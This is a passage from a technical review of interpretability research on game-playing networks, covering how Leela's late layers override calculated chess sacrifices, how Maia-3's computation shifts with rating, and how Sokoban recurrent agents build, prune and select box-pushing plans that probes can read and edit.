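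In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution involves a sacrifice, defined here as being down on material at some point compared with the start. The correct first move is a check in 76.9% and a capture in 77.9%, but Leela plays a quiet move instead in 68.3%. The solution ends in checkmate in 45.6%, and about half of those are mates in two.

The filter is more likely to keep positions with sacrifices, so the 87.3% figure makes these positions look more unusual than they are. In a fairer comparison, using a general set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles not filtered this way, 57% of the forgotten puzzles involve a sacrifice, compared with 26% of the solved ones.

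In one forgotten puzzle, Black can force mate in two by capturing on f1 with the queen. This move has a probability of 88.3% at layer 12, 30.6% at layer 13 and 5.8% in the final output, where the top move is a queen retreat to c8. Other cases are much less extreme. In another mate in two, the winning queen sacrifice finishes with 35.99% and a pawn move with 36.12%. Over the whole set, the median probability of the correct move falls from 26.2% at layer 13 to 15.9% at the end, so the discarded move usually had only a moderate probability before it fell.

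When the value head evaluates the boards after the correct move and after Leela's choice, it rates the correct move higher in 97.0% of forgotten puzzles. On the puzzle position itself, it estimates on average a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of a draw and 36.3% of a loss. After the correct move, the estimated chance of winning rises to 75.6%. For solved puzzles, it rises from 63.0% to 88.6%.

Sandmann and colleagues also checked whether the two heads agree about the puzzle position. If they do, the value of a position s should be close to the average value of the positions its moves lead to, weighted by the policy's probabilities:

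V(s) ≈ Σ π(m | s) · V(s after m), summed over all legal moves m

For forgotten puzzles, the right-hand side gives a 23.0% chance of winning, close to the value head's direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of the 23.0% comes from the small probability that Leela still assigns to the correct move. The policy and value heads are therefore mostly consistent with each other, and both underestimate the chance of winning.

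That agreement is some evidence against the idea that Leela fully computes the solution. The value head was trained on games in which a search chose the moves, and a search would nearly always find these solutions. If Leela's last layer still clearly represented the win, the value head should have learned to use that information. Either the late layers weaken the representation for both heads, or it was never very strong.

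### Whether Leela still looks ahead in these puzzles

An intermediate layer can also rank the correct move first for reasons unrelated to look-ahead. In the puzzle with the queen capture on f1, that capture already leads at layer 0 with 45.7%, and the second choice is another queen capture. Early layers favor captures in general, so this lead is little evidence of look-ahead. By layer 12 the other captures have low probabilities, which is better evidence that Leela has distinguished the winning one.

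The team tested for look-ahead directly by repeating the earlier patching, ablation and probing experiments on the forgotten puzzles. The log-odds of the correct move still work as a measure because Leela assigns that move some probability even when it plays another.

Patching the 3rd move's target square has an unusually large effect in the middle and late layers, as it does in solved puzzles. Cutting the connection between this square and the 1st move's target square in head L12H12 again lowers the log-odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. In 61.6%, cutting this one connection has a larger effect than cutting the head's other 4,095 together. In the puzzle with the capture on f1, cutting the connection lowers the probability of the capture from 5.8% to 1.0%.

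The effects are somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles. Sandmann and colleagues attribute this to the correct move's lower starting probability, which leaves its log-odds less room to fall. Log-odds have no lower limit, but in the team's published examples Leela rarely gives any legal move less than about 0.2%. A drop to that level lowers the log-odds by about 7.6 from the median for solved puzzles, 79.5%, but by only about 4.6 from the median for forgotten puzzles, 15.9%. This could explain the smaller effects, but so could weaker look-ahead.

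Probes correctly predict the 3rd move in up to 79% of forgotten puzzles, compared with 90% of solved ones. Probes trained on a network with random parameters also do worse on the forgotten puzzles, so the future move is probably harder to predict from the board. At least part of the drop is therefore not evidence that Leela looks ahead less well in these puzzles.

These experiments show that look-ahead is usually present in forgotten puzzles, but they provide less evidence that look-ahead put the correct move in first place. In the earlier test, cutting the look-ahead connections in two heads displaced the correct move in 44.4% of puzzles. Although this figure is a lower bound, simpler preferences may also have supported the correct move in many puzzles.

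The override happens late, though not always at the last step. The correct move ranks first after layer 13 in about 44% of the forgotten puzzles. The attention heads of layer 14 raise this share to 63.4%, and the feed-forward network that follows then pushes the correct move out of first place in all of these puzzles.

### A late preference for safe play

Since Leela so often replaces a sacrifice with a quiet move, the team looked for a general shift towards caution in its late layers. They measured caution with Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016 whose programmers wrote its evaluation rules by hand. It gives separate scores for features such as the safety of each king and the threats each side is making. For any such score c, the preference of layer ℓ is the average change in c that its policy would produce:

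Δc_ℓ = Σ π_ℓ(m) · [c(s after m) − c(s)], summed over all legal moves m

The team calculated π_ℓ(m), the probability that layer ℓ gives to move m, on 10,000 positions from engine games. The early and middle layers put more weight on making threats and exposing the opponent's king, while the late layers put more on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

This shift coincides with the steep rise in playing strength, so caution is probably a good policy in most positions. The shift doesn't show that caution causes the errors in forgotten puzzles. To test this, the team changed Leela's activations to weaken its preference for caution, a technique called steering, and counted how many puzzles it then solved.

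For each score, they first calculated which direction of change in the activations after a given layer most increases Δc in the final output. They averaged this direction g over the 10,000 positions and all 64 squares, then added a multiple of it to the vector at every square:

h′ = h + α · (average length of h) · g / ‖g‖

A positive α strengthens the preference and a negative one weakens it. The team tried values between −1.5 and 1.5 at every layer. They chose the best value on a random half of the 10,000 general puzzles, measured the solve rate on the other half, and repeated this for 200 random splits.

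Without steering, Leela solves 88.6% of the general puzzles. Steering at layer 13 to weaken its preference for reducing the opponent's threats gave the best result, raising the solve rate to 92.4%. Steering in random directions helped far less. With α = −0.5, a push half as long as a typical activation vector, Leela solved 519 puzzles it had missed before and failed 129 it had solved before. The same setting recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles, a separate set that the team had not used to choose the setting.

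### Does steering remove an override or just make Leela more aggressive?

The steered network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before steering. In these puzzles, no layer had ranked the correct move first, so the final layer had not discarded a correct answer from an earlier layer.

Forgotten puzzles make up a large part of the improvement from steering. In the general set, steering recovered 62.4% of them. The percentages and totals imply that the set contains about 450 forgotten puzzles and 700 that no layer had solved. Of the 519 puzzles gained, therefore, about 280 had been forgotten and about 240 had not been solved by any layer.

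A general push towards aggression would produce gains of both kinds. The winning move in a puzzle is often a check, a capture or a sacrifice, so making Leela more aggressive would help it find such moves whether or not it had calculated them. The 129 losses are a weak measure of the harm, because aggressive play also tends to work in the solved puzzles. Positions where a tempting sacrifice fails, or ordinary games, would measure it better, but the team tested steering only on puzzles.

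Several results suggest that steering does more than encourage forcing moves. It solved a much larger share of the forgotten puzzles than of those no layer had solved. The team also tested whether their scores merely reflect the type of move. Scores that better distinguish captures, checks, sacrifices and quiet moves tended to work better for steering, but the correlation with the share of forgotten puzzles recovered was only 0.45. All four scores related to safety worked better than this relationship would predict, though the score for the safety of the player's own king did so only slightly.

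Steering at layer 2, long before the override, gave the most informative result. Making Leela put more emphasis on the opponent's exposed king at that layer raised the solve rate to 92.1%, with 186 losses. In the 240 forgotten puzzles this recovered, the probability of the correct move stayed close to its usual course through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of its gain in log-odds appeared only in the final layer. Steering therefore mostly stopped the final layer from demoting a move that Leela already favoured. If it had helped Leela find better moves in general, the gain should have started earlier.

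The new puzzles do not necessarily contradict the override explanation either. The same caution could keep a correct move in second place at every layer, and the team's definition would not count that move as forgotten. Measuring the correct move's probability at each layer of these puzzles, with and without steering, would show whether it had been close to ranking first.

A general preference for caution probably contributes to many of Leela's errors in these puzzles, including some where look-ahead supports the right move. It is less certain that this preference acts specifically against solutions that Leela has calculated. Sandmann and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how the network implements the preference, and Stockfish's scores, which assess the board only one move ahead, may not match the features that Leela uses.

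### Why the final layer still helps

Leela is trained to match a search, not to solve puzzles. If the search favored quiet moves in these positions, the final layer would be following its training by favoring them too. To check, Sandmann and colleagues ran the search on every forgotten puzzle, using the settings from the run that produced Leela's training data. The search stopped after a median of 861 visits. On average, 93.1% of visits went to the correct move, which was the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles.

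Training on these positions would therefore have pushed Leela towards the solution, but the team thinks Leela most likely never encountered them. Leela had to learn preferences that work across the games it trained on, and a cautious preference can lower the average error while being wrong in rare positions where a sacrifice wins.

The table compares the policies after layer 13 and after the full network. Distance from the training target is the cross-entropy that Leela's training minimises, so lower is better. The last two rows show how often the full engine plays the correct move when its search is limited to eight positions.

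| Measure | Policy | Forgotten puzzles | Solved puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median probability of the correct move | Layer 13 | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| | Full network | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Distance from the training target | Layer 13 | 1.72 | 1.03 |
| | Full network | 2.22 | 0.52 |
| Correct after a search of eight positions | Layer 13 | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| | Full network | 53.7% | 99.98% |

The final layer moves Leela away from the correct move in forgotten puzzles and towards it in solved ones. This contrast is partly a result of the team sorting the puzzles by whether the full network solves them. The tournament doesn't depend on that sorting, and in it the final layer adds about 600 rating points. Without this layer, Leela would play some sacrifices it now rejects, but its play would be much weaker overall.

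A longer search of 2,048 positions finds the correct move in 99.1% of the forgotten puzzles, because the value head rates the position as winning once the search has played the first move. Without search, Leela doesn't apply the value head to the position after that move.

### One network at different skill settings

Leela's late layers contribute most of its strength, but comparing its layers does not show how their contributions would change if the same network played better or worse. The Maia networks allow this comparison because they imitate human players of a chosen rating. *Playing Dumb* (2026), a study of the earlier Maia-2, notes that in many positions, raising the rating while keeping every parameter fixed changes the network's choice from a mistake to the best move. As with the forgotten puzzles, a wrong move doesn't mean that the network can't find the right one.

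Litman used Maia-3, which has 23 million parameters and eight layers of 16 attention heads, to see where in the network the work happens at each rating. The network represents a rating k as a mixture of two learned vectors, one for weak play and one for strong play:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

The mixture is 86% weak at a rating of 700 and 50% weak at 2500. Litman collected 2,000 forks from human games on Lichess, 500 each by pawns, bishops, knights and rooks. Each fork won the queen by attacking it and the king at once. Litman used the head-removal test described earlier to calculate the average depth of the computation behind each fork at 19 ratings between 700 and 2500. The main results use only boards where the fork is Maia-3's top choice at every rating, so that changes in the chosen move don't affect the comparison.

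| Forking piece | Boards | Shift in average depth from 700 to 2500 |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.52 layers |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.55 layers |
| Knight | 368 | 0.88 layers |
| Rook | 238 | 0.52 layers |

The average moved deeper at each of the 18 steps for all four pieces. Shuffling the ratings 1,000 times did not produce shifts as large. Much of the change occurs among weak players. For knight forks, more than half occurs between ratings of 700 and 1100.

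The shift also occurs for moves that become less likely as the rating rises, so greater confidence in the fork does not explain it. On the same boards, the probability of the best move other than the fork falls from about 14% to between 6% and 9%, but the computation behind that move shifts 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper. Blunders that leave a piece to be captured also become less likely, and the computation behind them shifts 0.21 to 0.32 layers deeper. A second measure, the point at which the fork's score passes 75% of its final value, also comes later at higher ratings.

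The network keeps using its early computation as the rating rises, and one head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. For knight forks, the contributions of two deeper heads, in layers 5 and 7, grow to between four and eight times their original size, and by a rating of 2500 these two heads account for 30% of the total effect of all heads. The head in layer 5 mostly links squares a knight's move apart, often connecting a valuable piece to a square from which a knight could attack it.

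In both networks, stronger play goes with more influence from later layers, but the two studies measure different things. Litman's main results exclude boards where changing the rating changes the preferred move, so they do not show whether Maia-3, at a low rating, finds the better move internally and then discards it.

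## Evidence that Sokoban networks hold plans and act on them

Researchers used probes to read the DRC's plan. They then changed part of the plan, which the chess experiments did not do, and checked whether the agent followed the new version.

### Two labels for every square

Bush and colleagues expected a Sokoban agent to store its plan locally, because what happens on a square depends only on the squares next to it. They therefore labeled each square with the direction from which the agent will next enter it and the direction in which a box will next leave it. Either label is "never" if that event does not happen. The labels describe what the agent goes on to do, whether or not its moves are sensible.

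A three-by-three board shows how the labels add up to a plan. Its squares have chess-style names, from a1 at the bottom left to c3 at the top right. The agent stands on a2, a box is on b2, and the target is c3. The agent steps right onto b2, which pushes the box to c2. It then walks down to b1 and right to c1, steps up onto c2 and pushes the box onto the target. At the start, the labels are:

| Square | Agent will next enter | Box will next leave |
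|---|---|---|
| b2 | From the left | To the right |
| b1 | From above | Never |
| c1 | From the left | Never |
| c2 | From below | Upwards |
| The other five | Never | Never |

The box labels show the route from b2 through c2 to c3, and the agent labels show the walk from a2 through b2, b1 and c1 to c2. After the first step, both labels for b2 change to "never", because neither the agent nor a box will use that square again. The labels contain no times, so on a full board with four boxes, they can show a route for every box without showing which box the agent will push first.

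The labels treat the agent and the boxes differently because the agent pushes a box off a square by stepping onto it. Both labels for b2 therefore describe the same event. Bush and colleagues also trained one-square probes to predict the reverse, how the agent would leave a square and how a box would arrive. These probes did moderately worse for the agent and slightly worse for the boxes. Probes scored only a little higher on simpler labels that recorded just whether the agent or a box would use a square again, so the network seems to represent the directions as well.

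### Reading the plan

Bush and colleagues trained their probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from other levels. Some probes received the activations at a single square, and others received a three-by-three patch around it. The table gives their macro F1 scores.

| Label | Probe's view | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's entry | One square | 80.2% | 85.6% | 85.2% | 22.6% |
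| Agent's entry | Three by three | 88.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 46.2% |
| Box's exit | One square | 86.8% | 93.5% | 87.4% | 25.4% |
| Box's exit | Three by three | 93.7% | 94.7% | 93.9% | 52.3% |

A one-square probe on the raw board receives only the contents of that square. It predicts "never" well, but its F1 score is zero for three of the four directions. Adding the neighbouring squares to its input doubles its macro score. The same change adds at most about eight percentage points to the scores of probes on the network's activations, so most of the network's information about a square's future is stored in the activations at that square.

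The raw board is a fairly easy baseline to beat because a probe this simple cannot trace a route around walls. The comparison shows that the network has computed something about the future that is not obvious from its input, but not how the network computed it.

The decoded labels, when drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, and they often show a complete solution early in the episode. They also contain mistakes, such as a missing arrow in the middle of a route. The arrows for boxes contain far fewer mistakes than those for the agent, which are mostly wrong where the agent walks without pushing anything. Bush and colleagues suspect that the network mainly plans the box routes and then adds the agent's walking where needed.

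Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) measured how far ahead the network plans. Their probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. The median solution to an unfiltered training level takes 30 steps, so the plan can cover many levels from start to finish. The 90% figure counts only moves that took place, so unlike the probe's F1 score, it does not penalise predictions of pushes that never happened.

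### Steering the agent onto a longer route

To test whether the agent follows this plan, Bush and colleagues built two types of level, each with a short route and a long one. In the agent levels, both routes lead the agent to the area containing all the boxes and targets. In the box levels, three boxes start next to targets, and the agent can push the fourth to its target by either route. The team made 25 designs per type and used every design in eight orientations, giving 200 levels per type. Without intervention, the agent takes the short route.

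The team edited the plan by adding a probe's weights to the network's memory:

g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the 32 numbers that one layer's cell state holds for a square, and w_k is the probe's weights for label k. At every step, the team added the weights for "never" to the squares of the short route. They also added the weights for one direction to a single square of the long route, either the first square the agent would enter or the box's starting square. They stopped this second edit once the agent entered that square or pushed the box off it.

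An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the team repeated the experiment with random weights of similar size.

| Levels | Layer edited | Probe's weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
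| Box | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random weights worked surprisingly often in the agent levels, though their success varied greatly across the five sets tested. Disturbing every square of the short route may be enough to turn the agent away from it, whatever the disturbance represents. The box levels at layer 3 are clearer evidence, because random weights almost never worked there.

Without the "never" edits, success fell for both types of level, but much more for the agent levels. The 98.8% success rate therefore depends heavily on closing off the short route. The box levels are better evidence that the network takes up a new direction and continues from it.

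In the team's illustrated examples, the plan decoded four steps later followed the long route. The team had written only one arrow of that route, so the network must have computed the rest. This would be hard to explain if the edit had only influenced the agent's next action.

The strongest evidence comes from edits that improve the agent's play. Bush and colleagues used the corridor levels described earlier, where the agent without thinking steps always blocks the corridor with the nearer box and loses. One edit added an arrow at the mouth of the corridor, as if the plan already led the agent inside. The other added an arrow at the nearer box, pointing out of the way. Both edits let the agent solve levels it would otherwise have lost, which random damage to the network would be unlikely to do.

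The arrow at the mouth of the corridor is the more informative of the two because it represents a later step, and the agent changed its first push to fit. This edit worked very well at layer 2, where the box edit did no better than random weights. At layer 3, the box edit worked much better than the agent edit. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network detects conflicts between planned moves at layer 2 or between layers 2 and 3, then updates the box routes at layer 3.

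The plan's development during training fits this account. The team examined copies of the network saved every million steps for the first 50 million steps. The labels became readable during the same period that the agent began to benefit from extra thinking time. This is weaker evidence than the edits, since both changes could simply accompany a general improvement in play.

### Editing plans on hard levels

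The shortcut levels are simple and always offer a workable alternative. Taufeeque and colleagues edited plans in levels from the hard Boxoban set, where many alternatives lose the level. They used the smallest-change edit described earlier and also set the probe's scores for the other labels to zero. They checked whether the agent or box moved in the new direction.

They report an average success rate over about 24,000 edits and a best-case rate over about 8,000 positions. The best-case rate counts a position as a success if at least one of the three alternative directions worked without causing an obvious deadlock, in which a box can no longer reach a target. They ran the same tests on probes that predict which box the agent will push next and which target it will fill next.

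| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Average success of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box's direction | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Agent's direction | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

An average of 49.3% means that about one and a half of the three alternative box directions work in a typical position. The box edits seem to work only when they do not lead to an obvious deadlock, which would explain many of the failures. For example, the agent will not push a box against a wall if the box would later have to leave the wall to reach its target.

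One explanation for these failures is that the network checks the edited plan and rejects it. Taufeeque and colleagues suggest another: they edited only the current square, so the activations at other squares still encoded the old plan. Activations elsewhere in the network might already partly support a workable alternative, but they would not support a push into a deadlock. The failures suggest that the network combines information from several squares before it acts, but they do not prove that it evaluates each new plan.

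The network also tends to replace a bad plan once the editing stops. On an almost empty board, Taufeeque and colleagues wrote the first four pushes of a roundabout route into the network's plan. The agent made all four pushes, then worked out a shorter route from where it stood. Edits last longer when the alternative is just as good. In a level with two equally good paths, the unedited agent walked three steps to the right, turned back and went left. Editing its planned path on the first step was enough to commit it to either side.

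This tendency to replan probably explains some of the difference between the two studies. Bush and colleagues repeated their "never" edits at every step, which kept the network from returning to the short route. The agent probes also differed in that Bush and colleagues' probe predicted how the agent would enter a square, while Taufeeque and colleagues' probe predicted how it would leave, which is harder to read from the network. Taufeeque and colleagues' later edits to the path channels, the parts of the memory that hold the routes, showed that their agent probe was also flawed.

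The probe for the next box scored slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the network's activations with it rarely changed which box the agent pushed. The probe may have predicted the next box from the planned routes, even if the network never uses that information separately.

The predictions 50 steps ahead also leave it unclear whether the network uses the information a probe can read. The edits on hard levels changed the plan at a box's current square, so they do not show that the agent relies on the distant steps of its plan. The corridor levels provide some evidence that it does, because there an arrow for a later step changed the agent's first push.

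### Other networks and another game

Bush and colleagues trained two more DRCs for 100 million steps each. One of them, DRC(1,9), has one layer that runs nine times per game step, and it solved 84.9% of unseen levels. Probes could read both labels from its memory. Agent edits worked very well, and box edits worked less well but still much better than random weights.

DRC(9,1) has nine layers that run once, so it is closer to an ordinary recurrent network. It solved 94.2% of unseen levels. Only some of its later layers clearly represented the plan, with the box labels in layers 6 to 8 and the agent labels in layers 8 and 9. Box edits worked far better at layer 6 than at layer 8, although the probes were slightly more accurate at layer 8. Bush and colleagues suggest that the network changes its box plans at layer 6 and that later layers only pass them on, so the layer where probes read a plan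 most accurately may not be the best place to change it.

Taufeeque and colleagues studied the smallest version, DRC(1,1), which runs a single layer once per step. Their box probe reached an F1 score of 72.3% on medium levels. It predicted the next few pushes well but predicted distant pushes less accurately than the probe on DRC(3,3). They conclude that DRC(1,1) plans over shorter distances, but their evidence comes only from probes, with no edits to show that the agent uses the plan.

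Both teams also examined a ResNet, a convolutional network that has no memory between game steps and so, like Leela, must compute everything in one pass. Taufeeque and colleagues' box probe scored 84.5% using activations from all layers, but no more than 63.9% using any single layer. It predicted about 80% of box moves 50 steps ahead. The plan did not improve during the episode because the network had to rebuild it at every step. Their paper's introduction calls this plan causal, but the appendix on the ResNet reports only probe results.

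Bush and colleagues edited the plan of their own ResNet, which has 24 blocks of layers. Edits at the first block were very successful in both types of shortcut level, so a plan can influence behaviour without a recurrent network, at least in Sokoban. Their one-square probes for box directions improved until about block 10, and those for the agent's directions until about block 16. This suggests that the network computes the box routes first and then the agent's movements.

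The evidence from other games is much thinner. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC(3,3) on Mini PacMan, in which the agent eats food in a maze while ghosts chase it. They found little when they used their original label for the agent's future path. When they limited the labels to the next 16 steps, probes could predict which squares the agent would visit. Probes that also predicted the agent's direction worked much better when given a three-by-three view than when given one square, so the team could not tell exactly what the network represents.

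In their examples, the agent often seems to plan a path to a nearby goal, such as a pill that makes the ghosts edible, rather than to the end of the episode. That would make sense because moving ghosts can quickly spoil a long plan. But the team chose the 16-step labels after the first ones failed, and did not test any edits. The results therefore show only that the network carries some information about its near future.

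### A reinvestigation by AI agents

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave the same question to a team of AI agents. Chung also co-wrote the original study. The agents could run experiments and share results in a research environment called Station. They had the game and a trained Sokoban network, but not the original findings or internet access.

Du and Chung divided the original study's findings into 11 parts. The agents recovered an average of 8.33 of them (75.8%) over three runs. They were best at using probes to find representations of future moves, and less successful at changing the network's behaviour through edits or explaining how it builds a plan. They missed the finding that the network extends plans both forwards from boxes and backwards from targets.

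An AI model scored the agents' reports by comparing them with the original paper. One of the paper's authors checked six reports without knowing which system had written them or how the model had scored them, and agreed with 64 of the model's 66 judgments.

The AI models came out after the original paper, so their training data may have included its findings. This probably does not explain most of the result, because two other research systems built on the same models recovered only 6.1% to 19.2% of the findings. The experiment gives some independent support for the analysis, especially for the probes. But the agents studied a network that the researchers had already trained, so the experiment does not show how often training produces a network that plans.

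## How the Sokoban network builds, prunes and selects a plan

A probe can read the route along which the DRC will push a box, but it cannot show how the network found it. In *Interpreting learned search*, a version of their channel-by-channel study, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this search procedure to the network's weights. The DRC applies the same weights to every square of every board, so an explanation based on them is less tied to particular levels than one based on probes.

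### Path channels

The DRC has 96 channels, 32 in each of its three layers. The team inspected all of them by hand and sorted them into seven groups.

| Group | Channels | What strong activity on a square means |
|---|---|---|
| Box movement | 20 | A box will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Agent movement | 10 | The agent will leave this square in the channel's direction |
| Combined paths | 29 | A mixture of planned moves in two or more directions |
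| Next move, local | 4 | The agent is here and will move in the channel's direction |
| Next move, whole board | 4 | The agent will move in the channel's direction, wherever it is |
| Entities | 8 | Usually a target, sometimes a box or the agent |
| Unlabelled | 21 | Unclear |

The first three groups make up the 59 path channels. The box-movement group has three channels for up, six for down, five for left and six for right. Some channels mark a planned move with a strongly negative number instead of a positive one, but otherwise work the same way.

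The network turns the box routes into actions in stages. It copies each planned downward push into an agent-down channel, one square higher, where the agent has to stand to make the push. The agent-movement channels also compute the agent's path to each box. Four channels then select the move planned for the agent's current square, and four more spread that move across the whole board, where the final stage reads it.

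To check the labels, the team edited the channels in 10,000 game steps and counted how often this made the agent switch to an action the team had chosen. Edits to the box-movement channels succeeded 86.3% of the time, only slightly better than the earlier box probe's best-case rate of 82.5%. The probe had therefore already found most of what matters for boxes. Edits to the two next-move groups succeeded about 99% of the time, as expected for channels so close to the output.

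The team also applied the ablation described earlier, which removes only what a group of channels has stored from earlier steps. On medium levels, clearing the 59 path channels in this way lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while clearing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Clearing 37 randomly chosen path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%, so the number of channels does not fully explain the difference. The path channels therefore hold most of the stored plan, though the other channels also hold some information the network needs.

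### Building a route

The network builds the first pieces of a route directly from the board, using input filters that detect boxes and targets up to a few squares away. In a box-right channel, these filters activate squares to the right of a box, where a rightward route would begin, and squares to the left of a target, where it would end. These squares form short segments, which the network then has to join.

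The network extends its plan with small filters that the study calls plan extension kernels. If the plan pushes a box right from one square, a forward kernel activates the box-right channel on the next square to the right, where the box will arrive. A backward kernel activates the same channel on the square to the left, because the box must first reach its starting square and the default is that it comes from the left.

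Other kernels add turns to a route by passing activity from one direction's channels to another's. On the three-by-three board from the previous section, the box starts on b2 and the target is c3. A straight kernel would continue the first push, from b2 to c2, towards the right-hand edge. A turning kernel instead activates box-up on c2, which leads to the target. The straight kernels have larger weights, so routes turn mainly where they cannot continue straight.

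The kernels encode how a push changes a box's position, so Taufeeque and colleagues describe them as part of a learned transition model. The network extends each box's route separately and can extend several routes in the same tick. The kernels do not produce a representation of the whole board after each push.

On their own, the kernels would extend a route past its target and into walls. The input filters and the channels that mark targets prevent this by adding negative values where a route should stop. In one of the team's examples, the kernels of a box-right channel spread activity onto the box's square at one end of the route and the target's square at the other, and the negative values cancel it.

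These rules describe the kernels' average effect better than they describe each kernel. The team found the clean straight-line pattern by averaging over many channels. When they plotted the individual kernels connecting box-down channels, many showed the pattern but most did not.

### Pruning a route that hits a wall

The kernels that build a route can also remove it, because they carry negative values as well as positive ones. If a route growing forward from a box hits a wall, the backward kernels carry the wall's negative value back towards the box. If the route was instead growing backward from a target, the forward kernels carry that value back towards the target.

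The team illustrates this with a 20-by-20 level, using a version of the network adapted to larger boards. A path growing backward from the target reaches a junction, where it can continue straight or turn. The straight kernels are stronger, so the path continues straight until it meets a wall, turns there, and runs into a second wall. The negative value at the second wall spreads back along the path and weakens the straight option at the junction. The other branch then becomes active and meets the path growing from the box, completing the route.

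To test whether the negative values caused this change, the team made the values at the second wall positive. The network then kept the bad branch and tried to join the two paths through the wall.

They repeated the test on 512 levels, using cases where a planned square lost more than half its activity in one step, just after a neighbouring square in the same channel turned negative. Making the neighbour's value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in channels for the next few moves. The team attributes the lower figure to other uses of negative values in those channels, such as choosing between directions and avoiding deadlocks. The test may overstate the role of pruning, because making a value positive adds support for the path as well as removing the signal against it. Setting the value to zero would separate the two effects.

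The Sokoban research grew out of an earlier project on mazes, described in *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends*. The maze network spreads negative values back from each dead end. A junction turns negative if every path beyond it is negative, and positive if any is positive. This is enough to solve a maze without loops, because only one route remains. Sokoban levels often have several workable routes, so the DRC also needs a way to choose between them.

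### Choosing between two routes

The DRC chooses a direction on each square through winner-takes-all competition. Each path channel strengthens the channels for its own direction on that square and weakens those for the other directions, so a small initial lead grows until only one direction remains active.

A simplified calculation shows how quickly this can happen. By the end of training, the average weight is about 0.5 between channels for the same direction and about −0.2 between channels for different directions. With only two directions and no other inputs, each update would be:

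new down = 0.5 · down − 0.2 · right

new right = 0.5 · right − 0.2 · down

If down starts at 0.52 and right at 0.48, the first update reduces them to 0.164 and 0.136, and the second to 0.055 and 0.035. By the fourth update, right is below zero. Both numbers shrink because this calculation leaves out the other inputs, which keep the winning direction active in the real network.

Taufeeque and colleagues show the process on a level where a box can reach its target by two equally short routes, down then right or right then down. The table lists ticks from the start of the level, with three ticks per game step.

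| Tick | Game step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | First | Parts of both routes are active, and the down and right channels are about equally strong on the box's square |
| 3 to 5 | First and second | The extension kernels lengthen both routes and add their corners |
| 6 | Second | Down wins on the box's square |
| 7 to 8 | Third | The route that starts with down is completed, and the other one fades |

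The network chooses down over right because the channels for down reinforce themselves slightly more. A fixed bias in the weights, rather than any feature of this level, therefore determines which of the two equally good routes it takes.

When the team then set the kernels linking the box-down and box-right channels to zero and ran the level again, both routes stayed active. This is good evidence that the network uses these kernels to choose between routes, since it could still build each route without them.

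The competition appears early in training. For the first 10 million game steps, the weights between these channels stay close to zero. By 19 million steps, less than 1% of the full training run, each direction strengthens itself and weakens the others. The weights grow after that, but the pattern stays the same.

### Storing a later push on the same square

Competition between channels would be a problem if two boxes had to cross the same square in different directions. Suppose the agent must push one box right from a square and later push another box down from it. Both pushes belong to the same plan, but if their channels competed, the channel for the first push would erase the second push from the plan.

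The network avoids this by keeping separate channels for different time spans. Short-term channels mainly represent the next 10 steps, and long-term channels represent pushes roughly 10 to 50 steps away. Seven of the 20 box-movement channels are long-term. Only the short-term channels compete, so a long-term channel can hold the later push without the earlier one displacing it.

In the example, the short-term channel for right keeps the short-term channel for down inactive until the first box has moved. The input filters then detect the new positions of the agent and the box, and erase the completed push from the plan. No longer suppressed, the short-term channel for down takes over the push stored in the long-term channel. The team found this handover by averaging activity over many squares where a push right came before a push down.

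The two kinds of channel together predict box movements up to 50 steps ahead with a score above 95%. The score is the chance that a channel is more active on a square where its move will happen than on one where it will not.

Two directions active on the same square may therefore be two steps of one plan rather than rival plans. The level with two equal routes is better evidence of rivalry, because both routes are for the same box and only one can be used.

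### The same structures in other training runs

A single network might have learned an unusual solution, so the team trained four more DRC(3,3) networks from different random starting weights. They labelled the new networks' channels automatically, assigning a channel to a movement if the channel predicted that movement with a score above 95%. On the original network, the automatic labels agreed fairly well with the hand labels, with an F1 score of 73.7% for the box and agent channels.

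The four new networks each had 21 to 28 box channels and six to eight agent channels. All had both short-term and long-term channels, though one had only two long-term channels. These counts come from an automatic method and are not directly comparable with the hand-labelled groups. In the original network, for example, the automatic method found 31 box channels, compared with 20 labelled by hand.

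All four networks developed similar kernels for extending routes in a straight line. The team reports the full pattern of competition in most of the networks, but not all. It compared only the channels and weights of the new networks and did not repeat the edits or the pruning test. The results suggest that training a DRC(3,3) on Sokoban reliably produces this structure, but they do not show whether a different kind of network would learn it.

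### Whether this is search

By the 2024 definition given earlier, a network searches only if it chooses among several plans by evaluating them. Bush and colleagues argue that their DRC searches, based on how its decoded plans change from tick to tick.

In the examples, routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet, often for several boxes at once. The network also changes plans that would not work. In one level, it first plans to push a box down a corridor along the shortest route to a target. This would block the agent's way to another box, and within a few ticks the network switches to a longer route. In another level, it first plans to push two boxes onto the same target. One of them cannot reach any other target, and by the fifth tick the network plans to push the other box to a different one.

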